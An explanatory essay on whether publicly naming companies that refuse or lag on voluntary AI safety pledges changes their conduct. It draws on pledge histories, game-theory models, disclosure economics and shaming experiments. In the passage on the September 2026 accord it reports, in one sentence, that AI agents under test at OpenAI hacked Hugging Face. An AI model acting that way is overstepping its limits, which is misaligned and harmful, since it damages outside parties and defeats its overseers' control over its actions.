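# Does publicly naming holdouts make voluntary AI safety pledges stick?

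## AI safety pledges and the companies that refuse them or fall behind

An AI safety pledge is a public promise by an AI company to act in a stated way, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Since 2023, governments have collected several sets of these voluntary promises from the leading developers, mostly at summits and White House meetings. Unless a law backs a pledge, companies face no fine for breaking it or for not signing it.

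Voluntary pledges carry no penalty, so journalists, watchdog groups and academics publish the names of companies that have refused to sign or have not delivered, in the hope that embarrassment will serve instead. It is far from obvious that it can. Naming might get companies to sign, get them to keep their word afterwards, or produce only paperwork. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a company can evade a voluntary measure by not joining, by signing and doing nothing, by doing only part of what it promised, or by acting in ways that outsiders cannot check.

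### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to eight promises. The fact sheet is in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On safety, the companies promised to have insiders and outside experts test their systems before release, and to share what they learn about risks with one another, governments and researchers. On security, they promised to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to help outsiders find and report flaws. On public trust, they promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks; report publicly what their systems can and cannot do; research harms to society such as bias and loss of privacy; and build AI that helps with problems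 like cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies made the same promises on 12 September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple was the last to join, by itself, on 26 July 2024. The administration announced this as part of a longer progress report, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (White House, 2024).

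The July 2023 version of the commitments, as Wang and colleagues explain, covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it required very little of a company whose models trailed that frontier. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The White House assigned nobody to check compliance in the meantime and said only that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities".

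### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments co-hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), their main duty was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's policy on which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold, the point at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. The signers also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

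No other promise in the two pledges goes as far. Still, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". A company may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly, so it could apparently loosen its limits without breaking the pledge. It only has to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others help assess whether it follows its own framework.

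The safety promises fell due at the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes how the hosts had by then moved the summit series from an exclusive focus on safety to the adoption of AI. Three days before the summit opened, the UK government added four signers to its list. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, noted that two of them were Chinese, compared with only one of the original sixteen.

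| Pledge | Date | Companies that signed |
|---|---|---|
| White House, first round | 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House, second round | 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House, third round | 26 July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul, first signers | 21 May 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, Technology Innovation Institute |
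| Seoul, later signers | 7 February 2025 | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

Governments have kept using the method. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the Trump administration on independent audits and internal controls (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball (2026) reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Under deadlines added since, the companies are to set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluation by 31 December 2026, and to have internal controls and independent review committees in place by 31 January 2027. According to LaCasse (2026), in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, it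 is unknown what happens to a company that misses these deadlines.

### Holdouts, laggards and the people who name them

A holdout is a company that has not signed a pledge even though the pledge's sponsors asked it to, or observers expected it to. Google and Meta are current examples. On 9 November 2026, ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration organised by President Macron of France. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Google and Meta among the absent. Their absence was conspicuous because both had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. They could still sign, since the text remains open to new endorsements, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

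Identifying a holdout usually takes some inference, because a list of signers does not record who declined. Apple is missing from the Seoul list and xAI from all three rounds of the 2023 White House commitments, but neither document shows whether the company was invited. A company can also refuse one pledge and accept the next. Less than a month after the Paris Call, Google signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten broad statements about human-centred AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III.

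A laggard has signed a pledge but is late in keeping it or has kept only part of it. Mistral AI, the French developer, signed at Seoul, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later listed it in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* among the signers that had published no safety framework. Mistral went on to sign the Paris Call. A holdout that is publicly named can end the embarrassment by signing, which takes little immediate effort, but a laggard has to do the writing or other work it has put off.

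Several kinds of people and groups do the naming. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published a tracker of the Seoul signers just after the deadline and singled out several that had fallen short, including Meta and xAI. Academics such as Wang and colleagues publish scorecards that rate named companies against one set of criteria. Campaigners are blunter, and the 2026 website *Do not accept* shows Anthropic's promise to pause development that it could not make safe, crossed out. Legislators write open letters, and researchers at rival companies complain on social media.

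Journalists were naming holdouts before the Seoul summit. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to provide access. For its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

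The people who name holdouts can't punish a company directly. Naming puts pressure on a company only if it reaches others who can punish it and are willing to. Customers might buy elsewhere, employees might leave or turn down an offer, investors might worry about lawsuits, and governments might legislate or withhold contracts. The British ministry was in a position to act, but on that occasion it chose to praise the new pledge.

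### Signing, publishing and changing conduct

Much confusion about whether pledges work comes from treating three different outcomes as one: a company signs a pledge, publishes the document it promised, or changes what it does.

Signing a pledge is the easiest step to observe. Where the intended companies are known, anyone can work out uptake, the share of them that signed, from the list of signatories. Publishing a safety framework is nearly as easy to observe, but someone has to decide what counts as one. IBM, for example, summarised its existing AI governance practices, which METR did not accept as a safety framework for severe risks. A company's conduct is much harder to see from outside, including whether it ran a test that it would otherwise have skipped, held back a model, or spent more on guarding its weights.

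Symbolic adherence means signing or publishing documents without changing the conduct the pledge covers. Substantive adherence means a change in conduct that would not have happened without the pledge, or without the pressure to keep it. Wang and colleagues worry especially about symbolic adherence because a public commitment can create an "illusion" of significant action while the company changes nothing.

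A company can comply with a pledge, in the sense of doing what the signed text requires, without changing its behavior. One White House commitment was to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, and a company already selling tools for drug discovery could comply in full on the day it signed. Compliance scores can also miss promises that were kept. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit only where they found public documents from the company itself, and they concede that some may have kept promises without publishing any evidence. The average score they report, 54%, is therefore partly a measure of disclosure, and even a high score could reflect habits that predate the pledge.

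### Why a change after naming may have another cause

If a watchdog names a company for having no safety framework and the company publishes one three months later, the naming may not be the cause. The framework may already have been under legal review, a new law may have required it, or a large customer may have asked for it. The effect of naming is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done had nobody named it, and there is no record of the latter.

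Apple was absent from the White House commitments for a year and signed, as Wang and colleagues note, after launching Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features. Its absence may have become uncomfortable, but a simpler explanation is that the commitments now applied to an Apple product. The reasons four companies joined the Seoul list in February 2025 are similarly unclear, since they joined on the eve of a summit, when governments would want more signatories.

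The evidence from the White House accord of September 2026 is even less clear. According to Duball, AI agents under test at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a class action over the hack was under way. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored security concerns its staff raised months before the hack, and calls from several developers for a slower pace. Any of these might have led a chief executive to sign. But much of the bad press concerned OpenAI, and five other companies signed on the same day. This is weak evidence that something common to all six led them to sign. The president's invitation is the most obvious candidate.

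Competition between companies can hide the effect of naming holdouts as well as mimic it. According to *Do not accept*, Anthropic dropped its promised pause, arguing that pausing made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead. If competition is leading companies to abandon their promises, naming holdouts could be slowing the decline even though observers see only the decline itself. It is also unclear why earlier signers tended to score higher, as Wang and colleagues found. The pledge might have had more time to affect them, or the companies with the best existing practices might simply have been the readiest to sign.

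The usual way to test whether naming laggards works is to compare them with similar companies that nobody named. If a tracker lists six laggards and three of them publish a safety document within the year, while two of six similar unlisted companies also publish one, then naming accounts for perhaps one of the three documents. This comparison is hardly possible for AI pledges, because only twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments and a tracker that covers them all leaves no unnamed laggards. As a partial substitute, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company report, six months after signing, what it did for each promise, so that outsiders can better judge what it changed because of the pledge. Without such reports, researchers have to use larger samples from other industries, where raters have graded hundreds of companies and left comparable ones ungraded.

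## How being named could change a company's choice

A company that a government has asked to sign a safety pledge can refuse, sign and comply, or sign and break the promise. Naming holdouts makes refusing less attractive, and naming laggards does the same for breaking the promise. A small model with invented numbers, not taken from the published literature, can illustrate how these two pressures interact.

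### Refuse, comply or break the promise

Suppose the company picks the option with the smallest loss. If it refuses to sign, it loses n when critics name it as a holdout. If it signs and complies, it loses c, the expense of doing what the pledge asks beyond what it would have done anyway. If it signs and breaks the promise, its expected loss is p × b, where p is the chance that somebody exposes it and b is the loss if they do. Both n and b represent customers, staff, investment or political goodwill lost through bad publicity. Laboratory experiments that expose the least cooperative member of a group roughly test whether n is above zero.

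If complying costs 10, in arbitrary units, the choice depends on the other two costs.

| Penalty for refusing (n) | Cost of complying (c) | Expected penalty for breaking the promise (pb) | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4 | Refuse |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | Sign and break the promise |
| 6 | 10 | 12 | Refuse |
| 12 | 10 | 12 | Sign and comply |

At n = 2 and pb = 4, the company refuses because few people mind. If a campaign against holdouts raises n to 6, the company signs but doesn't comply, since it would lose 4 by breaking the promise and 6 by refusing. Suppose a watchdog then starts checking signers carefully, which raises pb to 12. A company facing the choice now would refuse again, because it would lose 6 from the embarrassment of holding out and 10 by complying. The company signs and complies only when n rises to 12 as well. Meta's refusal to sign the European Union's code of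 practice for AI may be a real case of scrutiny deterring a signature.

In general, the company complies only if c is lower than both n and pb. Pressure on holdouts alone produces symbolic signatures, while scrutiny of signers alone deters signing. At n = 6 and pb = 12, for example, the company would still refuse to sign if a watchdog doubled pb to 24. A list of signers doesn't show whether the pressure has worked, because the company signs both at n = 6 and pb = 4 and at n = 12 and pb = 12, but complies only in the second case.

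The pledge's sponsor can also get more compliance by asking for less. If c were 1, the company would sign and comply in all four cases. Some easy promises are worth having, such as a channel for outsiders to report security flaws. Still, a pledge that takes almost nothing to keep probably asks for little that the company was not already doing.

The model leaves out timing. The penalty for refusing comes at once, and is probably highest in the week of a summit, while exposure for a broken promise may come years later or never. A company that cares more about this month than about next year will therefore lean towards signing. It may still intend to comply. At n = 12 and pb = 12, for example, it may sign because it expects compliance to cost 10, then find a year later that a competitor's new AI model has pushed the cost to 15.

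### When rivals comply too

The cost of keeping a safety pledge depends partly on what competitors do. A month of extra safety testing loses a company more sales if its rivals release their models in that month than if they are testing too.

Suppose five identical companies face a cost of complying, c, that is 10 for a company complying alone and falls by 2 for each rival that also complies. Refusing and breaking the promise each cost 7. If nobody complies, nobody wants to start, because 10 is more than 7. But if two companies comply, the other three each face a cost of 6 and join them, which lowers the cost to 2 for all five. The group is therefore stable when everyone complies and when nobody does, and two companies can move it from non-compliance to compliance if they can each bear a cost of 8 until the rest follow.

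In this situation, naming can work without outweighing the full cost of 10. If it raises the two penalties from 7 to 9, one complying company is enough to make the others comply. Naming may also appear to do nothing for a long time and then seem to work on everyone at once, which would make its effect hard to measure company by company. The process can also run in reverse. If three of five complying companies drop out, the remaining two face a cost of 8 and follow them. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promised pause, that rivals kept racing ahead, fits this pattern. But outsiders can't observe c, so a company can also give this reason as an excuse.

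One way around the problem is a conditional pledge, in which each company promises to act only once a named set of rivals has made the same promise. No company then risks losing 10 by complying alone, which removes perhaps the most respectable argument for holding out. But if the pledge requires every rival to join, any one of them can block it, though critics would know exactly whom to name. Conditions also do little for promises such as writing a safety framework, which takes about the same effort whatever other companies do. The burden of delaying a release depends more on competitors.

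### Optional commitments in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) analyses a conditional pledge of this sort using evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members tend to copy whichever strategy is earning most. In the paper's model, two companies race for a large prize. A company that cuts corners on safety works faster and spends less, but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

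In the paper's main settings, the prize is worth 100 per round of development and cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is 50%. If we ignore the small earnings along the way, two safe companies get 50 each. If one cuts corners against a safe rival, it averages 75 and the rival gets nothing. If both cut corners, they average 37.5 each. Each company does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, although both would prefer both being safe to both cutting corners. By being safe, a company gives up 37.5 against a reckless rival and 25 against a safe one. It gives up less when its rival complies, but still enough that a bare promise would not hold.

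Han and colleagues then let the companies agree beforehand to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. If a company accepts and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down, but a company that openly refuses is not punished.

At intermediate levels of risk, where safety is best for the group but companies would neglect it, the most successful strategy is to accept the agreement, keep it if the other company also accepts, cut corners if it doesn't, and punish companies that accept and then cheat. Refusers do badly against companies using this strategy, because those companies cut corners against them. With the numbers above, a refuser gets 37.5, while two companies that keep the agreement get 50 each, less a small cost of making it. The conditional pledge therefore penalizes refusal by up to 12.5, even if nobody publishes the refuser's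 name.

The agreement matters less when disaster is either very likely or unlikely. When it is very likely, companies act safely without the agreement. When it is unlikely, open refusers come to dominate, and Han and colleagues count this as a good result because faster innovation is then worth the risk. They object to punishing everyone who takes risks, since nobody knows how large the risks are early in a technology's life. That objection also applies to naming holdouts, but it is weaker than it looks for advanced AI, because a disaster in the model destroys only the risk-taker's own gains. If a disaster also harmed the public, refusing would be acceptable over a much narrower range of disaster probabilities.

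In the model, cheats survive when punishing them slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead, which is close to what naming laggards is meant to do. But they do not model how anyone would find out who had cheated, and finding that out is often the hardest part with AI pledges.

### What audiences infer from silence

An old argument in economics implies that outsiders should not need to find out what a company is withholding. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that buyers will expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable, and Sanford Grossman made a related argument the same year. Economists call the process that follows "unravelling".

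If five AI companies have safety test scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 and none publishes its score, the public assumes each scored the average, 50. The companies with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The average of the silent companies then falls to 30, so the company with 50 publishes too. That lowers the average to 20, so the company with 30 publishes. Only the worst company is left, and naming it would add no information because everyone can already work out why it is silent.

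Unravelling requires that publishing takes little money or effort, and that the audience can verify what a company publishes, knows the company has results to publish, and assumes the worst if it stays silent. People often judge silence too generously. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed good information and withheld bad. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. If the public keeps assuming that any silent company would score 50, companies with scores of 30 and 10 can stay silent and pass as average. The public may be slow to correct this assumption about AI companies, because severe failures are rare enough that a silent company can go years without one.

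Most people never notice that a safety report is missing. If a journalist writes that a company promised a report and has not published it, readers can hold that against the company. Naming should therefore have a modest effect, strongest among people who had not noticed the missing report and weak among experts who already assume the worst when a company doesn't publish.

### Selective disclosure under threat of audit

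A company that does not want to look silent can publish its good results and leave out the rest. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, modelled this behaviour for environmental claims. They define greenwash as disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding bad news, to create too favourable an impression. In one of their examples, Royal Caribbean promoted its advanced wastewater treatment when it had installed the equipment on only 3 of its 26 cruise ships.

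In the model, a company has two activities, each of which succeeds with probability r and otherwise fails. The manager learns each outcome with probability θ before deciding what to disclose, and can withhold outcomes but cannot lie about them. If the company announces one success and says nothing about its other activity, an activist investigates and may prove that the company hid a failure and impose a penalty. A company that discloses nothing faces no penalty, since it has claimed nothing.

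With no threat of a penalty, a manager who knows of one success and one failure always announces the success and hides the failure. This greenwash becomes rarer as the expected penalty rises, and it disappears once the expected penalty is at least as large as the difference in value between a success and a failure. Instead of greenwashing, the manager discloses both outcomes if the company's r is below 1/(2 − θ) and neither if it is above.

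If a company has a 50% chance of knowing how an activity turned out, its response to the threat of being named depends on whether its success rate is above or below about 0.67. A company with a success rate of 0.6 becomes fully open, while one with a success rate of 0.8 goes silent. The public already expects the better company to succeed, so announcing a success would improve its reputation only slightly, while admitting a failure would damage it a lot. Its silence also arouses little suspicion, because it may well not know its results. If its chance of knowing rises to 90%, the threshold rises to 0.91 and the company with the 0.8 success rate discloses everything.

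In the simple model, scrutiny of companies that make claims can drive some of them out, as it does at n = 6 and pb = 12. Lyon and Maxwell find this too, but in their model scrutiny also makes other companies more honest. For AI, the companies most likely to go quiet would be those with a good reputation for safety and patchy testing. A pledge to run particular tests might help, because a company can't plausibly say it has nothing to report once outsiders know it has run them. But this also gives a company that fears bad results some reason not to test. Lyon and Maxwell find a similar problem with environmental management systems, the internal procedures companies use to track their environmental impacts. In their model, managers have no incentive to adopt one.

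Lyon and Maxwell's evidence that real companies behave this way is suggestive at best. They note that after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters, and that Exxon's competitors were among those that wrote more. They attribute this to greater scrutiny of the whole industry. But longer reports are not necessarily more candid. The model also takes a company's environmental performance as given, so it explains what companies disclose under threat of exposure but not whether they pollute less.

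### Whether anyone will pay to investigate

Lyon and Maxwell assume that the activist investigates, but investigations take time and money, and a journalist can write up a company's press release instead. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) includes the choice of whether to investigate in an evolutionary model of AI developers, users, regulators and commentators such as journalists. In the model, which does not include pledges, developers build safely or unsafely, and users either follow the commentators' advice or never adopt the technology.

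A commentator can either investigate what a developer is doing or guess. Investigating is worthwhile if its cost is less than the product of three quantities: the share of users who follow commentators, the chance that a guess would be wrong, and the combined value of the reputation gained by being right and lost by being wrong. Suppose all users follow commentators, guesses are wrong half the time, and the gain and the loss are each worth 1. Investigating is then worth 1, so a commentator will do it at a cost of 0.5 but not at a cost of 5. At a cost of 5, the gain and loss together would have to exceed 10.

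When commentators do report accurately on developers, Balabanova and colleagues find that developers build safely even without effective regulators. The model's settings make this outcome fairly easy to reach. A developer earns 4 from a user who adopts its product, and safety costs it 0.5. If the product is unsafe, accurate reporting takes away the whole 4, eight times the cost of safety. Balabanova and colleagues also had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the four roles, with broadly similar results. But the prompts spelled out the payoffs, so these results are better evidence of how the game works than of how real companies behave.

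In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, a follow-up with many of the same authors, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) removed the regulator. Users can pay for a careful outlet that is usually right about which developers are safe, or follow a free one that is right half the time. Safe development does not take hold if the careful outlet is too unreliable, if it costs users too much, or if safety costs developers too much. The higher either cost is, the more accurate the reports have to be.

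Under their payoffs, reporting encourages safety only if it is accurate enough. If all users follow an outlet that is right with probability q, being safe raises a developer's chance of adoption from 1 − q to q. Safety is therefore worthwhile only if 2q − 1 times the value of adoption exceeds the cost of safety. If adoption is worth 4 and safety costs 1, reports must be right more than 62.5% of the time. If safety costs 3, they must be right more than 87.5% of the time. An outlet that accuses everyone gives nobody a reason to improve. False accusations also weaken the incentive to keep a pledge. At n = 12 and pb = 12, if a company expects them to cost it another 3 even when it complies, complying costs 13 in total and the company won't do it.

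Under these payoffs, users also gain nothing by paying for even the most accurate reporting once nearly every developer is safe. They do better to adopt whatever is on offer, which lets developers cut corners again. Good coverage of AI safety may therefore be hardest to fund when it seems to be working, unless donors or governments pay for it.

Both models probably overstate what the press can do about severe risks, because they concern products that harm their own users. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues open with such cases. Google adjusted its AI search answers after one recommended using glue to keep cheese on pizza, and Apple apologised and made the review of Siri recordings opt-in after the Guardian reported that contractors were listening to private ones. Users had their own reasons to care, and the fixes cost little compared with the companies' budgets. If an AI model helps someone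 build a weapon, most of the victims are not its customers, who may even prefer a model with fewer restrictions.

### When criticism rewards defiance

All of these models assume that exposure harms the company. Some political scientists doubt that this holds for governments accused of human rights abuses. Rochelle Terman of the University of Chicago argues, in an essay for Public Seminar, that the effect of shaming depends on the relationship between the critic and the target. A government has reason to listen to an ally, because it values the relationship and the criticism is credible. It has no such relationship with a rival, and can dismiss the criticism as an attempt to harm it. Its public may also rally behind it, and leaders then win support by resisting foreign pressure and lose legitimacy if they give in, Terman told UChicago News.

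Terman's main example is Uganda's anti-homosexuality bill of 2009. Western governments condemned it and some suspended aid. Many Ugandans came to see the bill as a symbol of national independence, and parliament passed it unanimously even though, by Terman's account, President Museveni wanted a more moderate outcome. Leaders may even invite foreign criticism. In CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*, Terman suggests that Vladimir Putin probably promoted Russia's law against "gay propaganda" partly to benefit from the Western reaction.

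Shaming a rival is easy and popular at home, whereas shaming an ally risks a useful relationship. Terman concludes that shaming is most common where it is least likely to work. A study that pools all criticism will therefore contain mostly criticism from rivals, and could find no average effect even if criticism from allies works well.

In the three-option model, backlash lowers n, the net penalty for refusing. At n = 12 and pb = 12, the company complies. If defying this particular critic earns it applause worth 4 from people whose support it wants, n falls to 8 and the company refuses. If the applause were worth more than 12, naming the company would make it more inclined to hold out than not naming it.

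Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, explains backlash through group psychology. People who hear an outsider condemn their group's customs tend to take it as contempt, and traditional leaders can use that anger to organise resistance. Snyder finds that shaming is least likely to backfire when it concerns specific acts that the target can change, comes from inside the group, avoids condemning widely held attitudes, and also puts pressure on the wrongdoer's associates.

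The theory suggests that an AI company will give a complaint more weight if it comes from the company's own engineers, large customers or investors than if it comes from a competitor or a campaign group that wants the company closed. Saying "You promised a safety framework by February and have not published one" should work better than accusing the company of not caring whether people die. A company should be most likely to defy its critics when it has an audience that enjoys defiance, such as admirers of a combative founder or politicians who dislike regulation. An American company criticised by foreign regulators might find such an audience in Washington. The effect is harder to predict when a researcher at one AI company criticises another, because the critic is both a commercial rival and a professional peer.

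Companies will probably react with less backlash than countries, because few people take an insult to their software supplier personally, and an employee can change jobs far more easily than a citizen can change nationality. Snyder also restricts the argument to emotionally charged criticism that humiliates the target and attacks its identity. Factual reports and numerical ratings are milder, so a table of which companies have published a safety framework should provoke much less resentment than a website that calls one of them a liar.

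## Experiments that expose the least cooperative

If nobody minds a reputation for being uncooperative, the penalty for refusing in the three-option model is zero and naming holdouts is wasted effort. Researchers can test this directly by exposing randomly chosen subjects and comparing them with the rest. A difference too large to be luck must come from the exposure. Most of the subjects have been students or taxpayers, though one large experiment in China involved companies.

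### Games in which the lowest givers lose their anonymity

Economists often study cooperation with a public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter then enlarges the pot and divides it equally among all players. The group earns most if everybody gives everything, but each player earns most by giving nothing and sharing in what the others gave.

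In *Shame and honour drive cooperation* (2011), Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues had 180 first-year science students at the University of British Columbia play in groups of six. Each student started with 12 Canadian dollars and decided in each of 12 rounds whether to give one dollar or keep it. The students played under pseudonyms, but each group came from a single class and would meet again during the term. A third of the groups knew that after round 10 the two lowest givers would have to come to the front and write their names under the words "I donated least". Another third knew that the two highest givers would do the same under "I donated most". The rest stayed anonymous.

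Over the first ten rounds, the anonymous groups gave an average of $22.10 out of a possible $60. The groups that faced shame gave $33.80, or 53% more, and those that could win honour gave $32.60, or 48% more. These figures are imprecise because each condition had only ten groups, and the threat of shame could plausibly raise contributions by anything from a few per cent to 100%.

Giving in the shame groups fell once the exposure was over. In the last round, the exposed players gave 15 cents on average, while players who had been honoured gave 55 cents. The exposed players had been the lowest givers all along, which partly explains the gap. But the drop in the groups' total giving suggests that the threat of exposure had raised giving, not the exposure itself. A watchdog that has published its list may therefore have lost much of its leverage, unless companies expect another list.

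In *Recognizing Contributors* (Samek and Sheremeta, 2014), 160 students at Purdue University played 20 rounds in groups of five. After every round, everyone could see the five amounts given, and the researchers varied whose photograph and first name appeared beside them. Players gave 29.3% of their money when nobody was identified and 55.3% when everybody was. Identifying only the two lowest givers raised giving about as much as identifying all five. Identifying only the two highest made no significant difference, perhaps because players who saw themselves at the top felt taken advantage of and gave less.

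The two experiments found different results for honour but similar results for shame. *Selective Recognition*, a field experiment on charitable donors, supports the Vancouver result. It found that naming only the highest or only the lowest donors had the strongest effect. On this evidence, a watchdog does not need to grade everyone, and a list of the worst performers may be enough.

In both student games, though, players were exposed for giving less than the others, so someone nearly always finished at the bottom however much the group gave. A ranking of AI companies works the same way. It keeps pressure on all of them, but it can also embarrass a company that has done everything it promised. By contrast, every company can get off a list of signers that have no safety framework.

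### Pledges with a grade attached

The players in these games had made no promises. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) added promises and grades to a harder game in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*. They wanted to imitate the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty under which countries set their own targets and review one another's progress.

The subjects were 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of five. Each player held 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 each and 15 expensive chips worth €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20 in a "catastrophe". Above 50, each extra chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, reaching zero at 100.

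Above the threshold, a player who gives an expensive chip spends €1 and gets back only €0.45, from a €0.05 payment and a €0.40 reduction in the expected loss. The five players together gain €2.25. Each would therefore like the others to pay. Below the threshold, the same chip returns only €0.25 to the whole group, so a player who expects the others to fall short has a good reason to give nothing.

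The players chose a group target, announced nonbinding individual pledges, and then gave their chips in two stages. In all but the comparison groups, they also graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw the average grades. The grades did not affect earnings. Depending on the version, the grading came after the pledges, between the two stages of giving, or at the end, when it could affect giving only because players knew it was coming.

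Grading raised players' targets and pledges more than their contributions. Without grading, players proposed group targets of about 79 chips. When the grades came after the pledges or at the end, they proposed about 13 more, and pledges rose as well. The largest increase in contributions, 19%, came with grading at the end and could have been luck (p = 0.11), though it cut the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. With nine or ten groups per version, Barrett and Dannenberg could not have reliably detected a modest effect, so their result is better read as a small or uncertain effect than as no effect.

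Low pledges predicted behaviour better than high ones. Players who pledged little almost always gave little, while those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes very little. At the end of the game, if two players had given the same amount, the one who had pledged more tended to get the worse grade. A player could therefore have avoided some disapproval by promising less, and companies have the same incentive when an AI scorecard marks them against their own promises. Players also graded themselves roughly one grade better than their peers graded them, which is a reason to be wary of companies' self-assessments.

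This is the closest of the laboratory games to a safety pledge with a scorecard. A few players decide how much to promise, as the Seoul signers did when they set their own danger thresholds. Keeping the promise is expensive and worth more if the others keep theirs, and the only sanction is a public mark. The match is imperfect, partly because no player could decline to pledge, so the experiment is about laggards rather than holdouts.

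Two other features of the experiment probably make grading look less effective than it would be for AI companies. The comparison groups could already see what everyone had pledged and given, so the grades added only an opinion, whereas a scorecard may reveal a missing safety report that few people had noticed. The players were also identified on screen only by letters from A to E, so a bad grade could not hurt anyone's reputation outside the experiment.

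### Energy savers and tax debtors

Around 1980, Michael Pallak and colleagues tested whether publicity would get households in Iowa to save energy. According to the psychologist Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*, advice on saving energy had no effect by itself. The researchers then offered to name other households in a newspaper article as public-spirited savers, and those households cut their use of natural gas by about 12% in the first month. They kept saving for the rest of the winter even after the researchers wrote to say that no names would appear. Perhaps they had come to think of themselves as people who save energy. However, the publicity was an honour for volunteers, and a company that has resisted a pledge may react differently.

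Tax debtors are closer to laggards, since they owe something and have not delivered it. For *Shaming Tax Delinquents*, Perez-Truglia and Troiano (2015) wrote to 34,334 people whose names Kansas, Kentucky and Wisconsin had already put on public lists of debtors. Each letter listed the recipient and nine other local debtors, with the amounts they owed, and explained how to search the state's website. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of recipients that theirs was the only household in the area to get such a letter, and told the rest that other households nearby had received one too. Both statements were true, but only the second group had a new reason to think that their neighbours might look them up.

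Among people with the smallest debts, from $250 to $2,273, the extra visibility raised the share who paid within ten weeks by 2.1 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. It had no detectable effect among people who owed more. A likely explanation is that debtors value their reputation among neighbours about equally, whatever they owe, so protecting it may be worth paying $250 but not $15,000. People with large debts may also be poorer or less easily embarrassed, and the researchers could not test this by assigning debts at random. A reminder of the interest on the debt raised the share who paid by 0.7 points overall, and its effect depended less on how much people owed, presumably because interest grows with the debt.

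The experiment probably underestimates the effect of public lists, because everyone in it had ignored official warnings and was already on a list. People who are easily embarrassed had presumably paid before being listed. Perez-Truglia and Troiano cite the chairman of California's tax board, who said that 41% of the debtors about to appear on its first list arranged to pay before publication. The same selection would apply to AI companies, and a signer still on a tracker a year after the deadline probably doesn't much mind being listed.

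*No shame in my name* (Manwaring and Regan, 2024), a newer experiment, found an unwelcome side effect. The researchers worked with the city government of Kampala, Uganda, where owners pay the annual property tax on only 10–11% of liable properties. In June 2020 they texted some of the roughly 70,000 landlords in their sample about what the city would publish, and in December they sent out the names.

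| Text message to the landlord | Change in the likelihood of paying |
|---|---|
| Warning that the city would name non-payers | +17% |
| Promise that the city would honour payers | −16% |
| List of people who had not paid | −21% |
| List of people who had paid | −19% |

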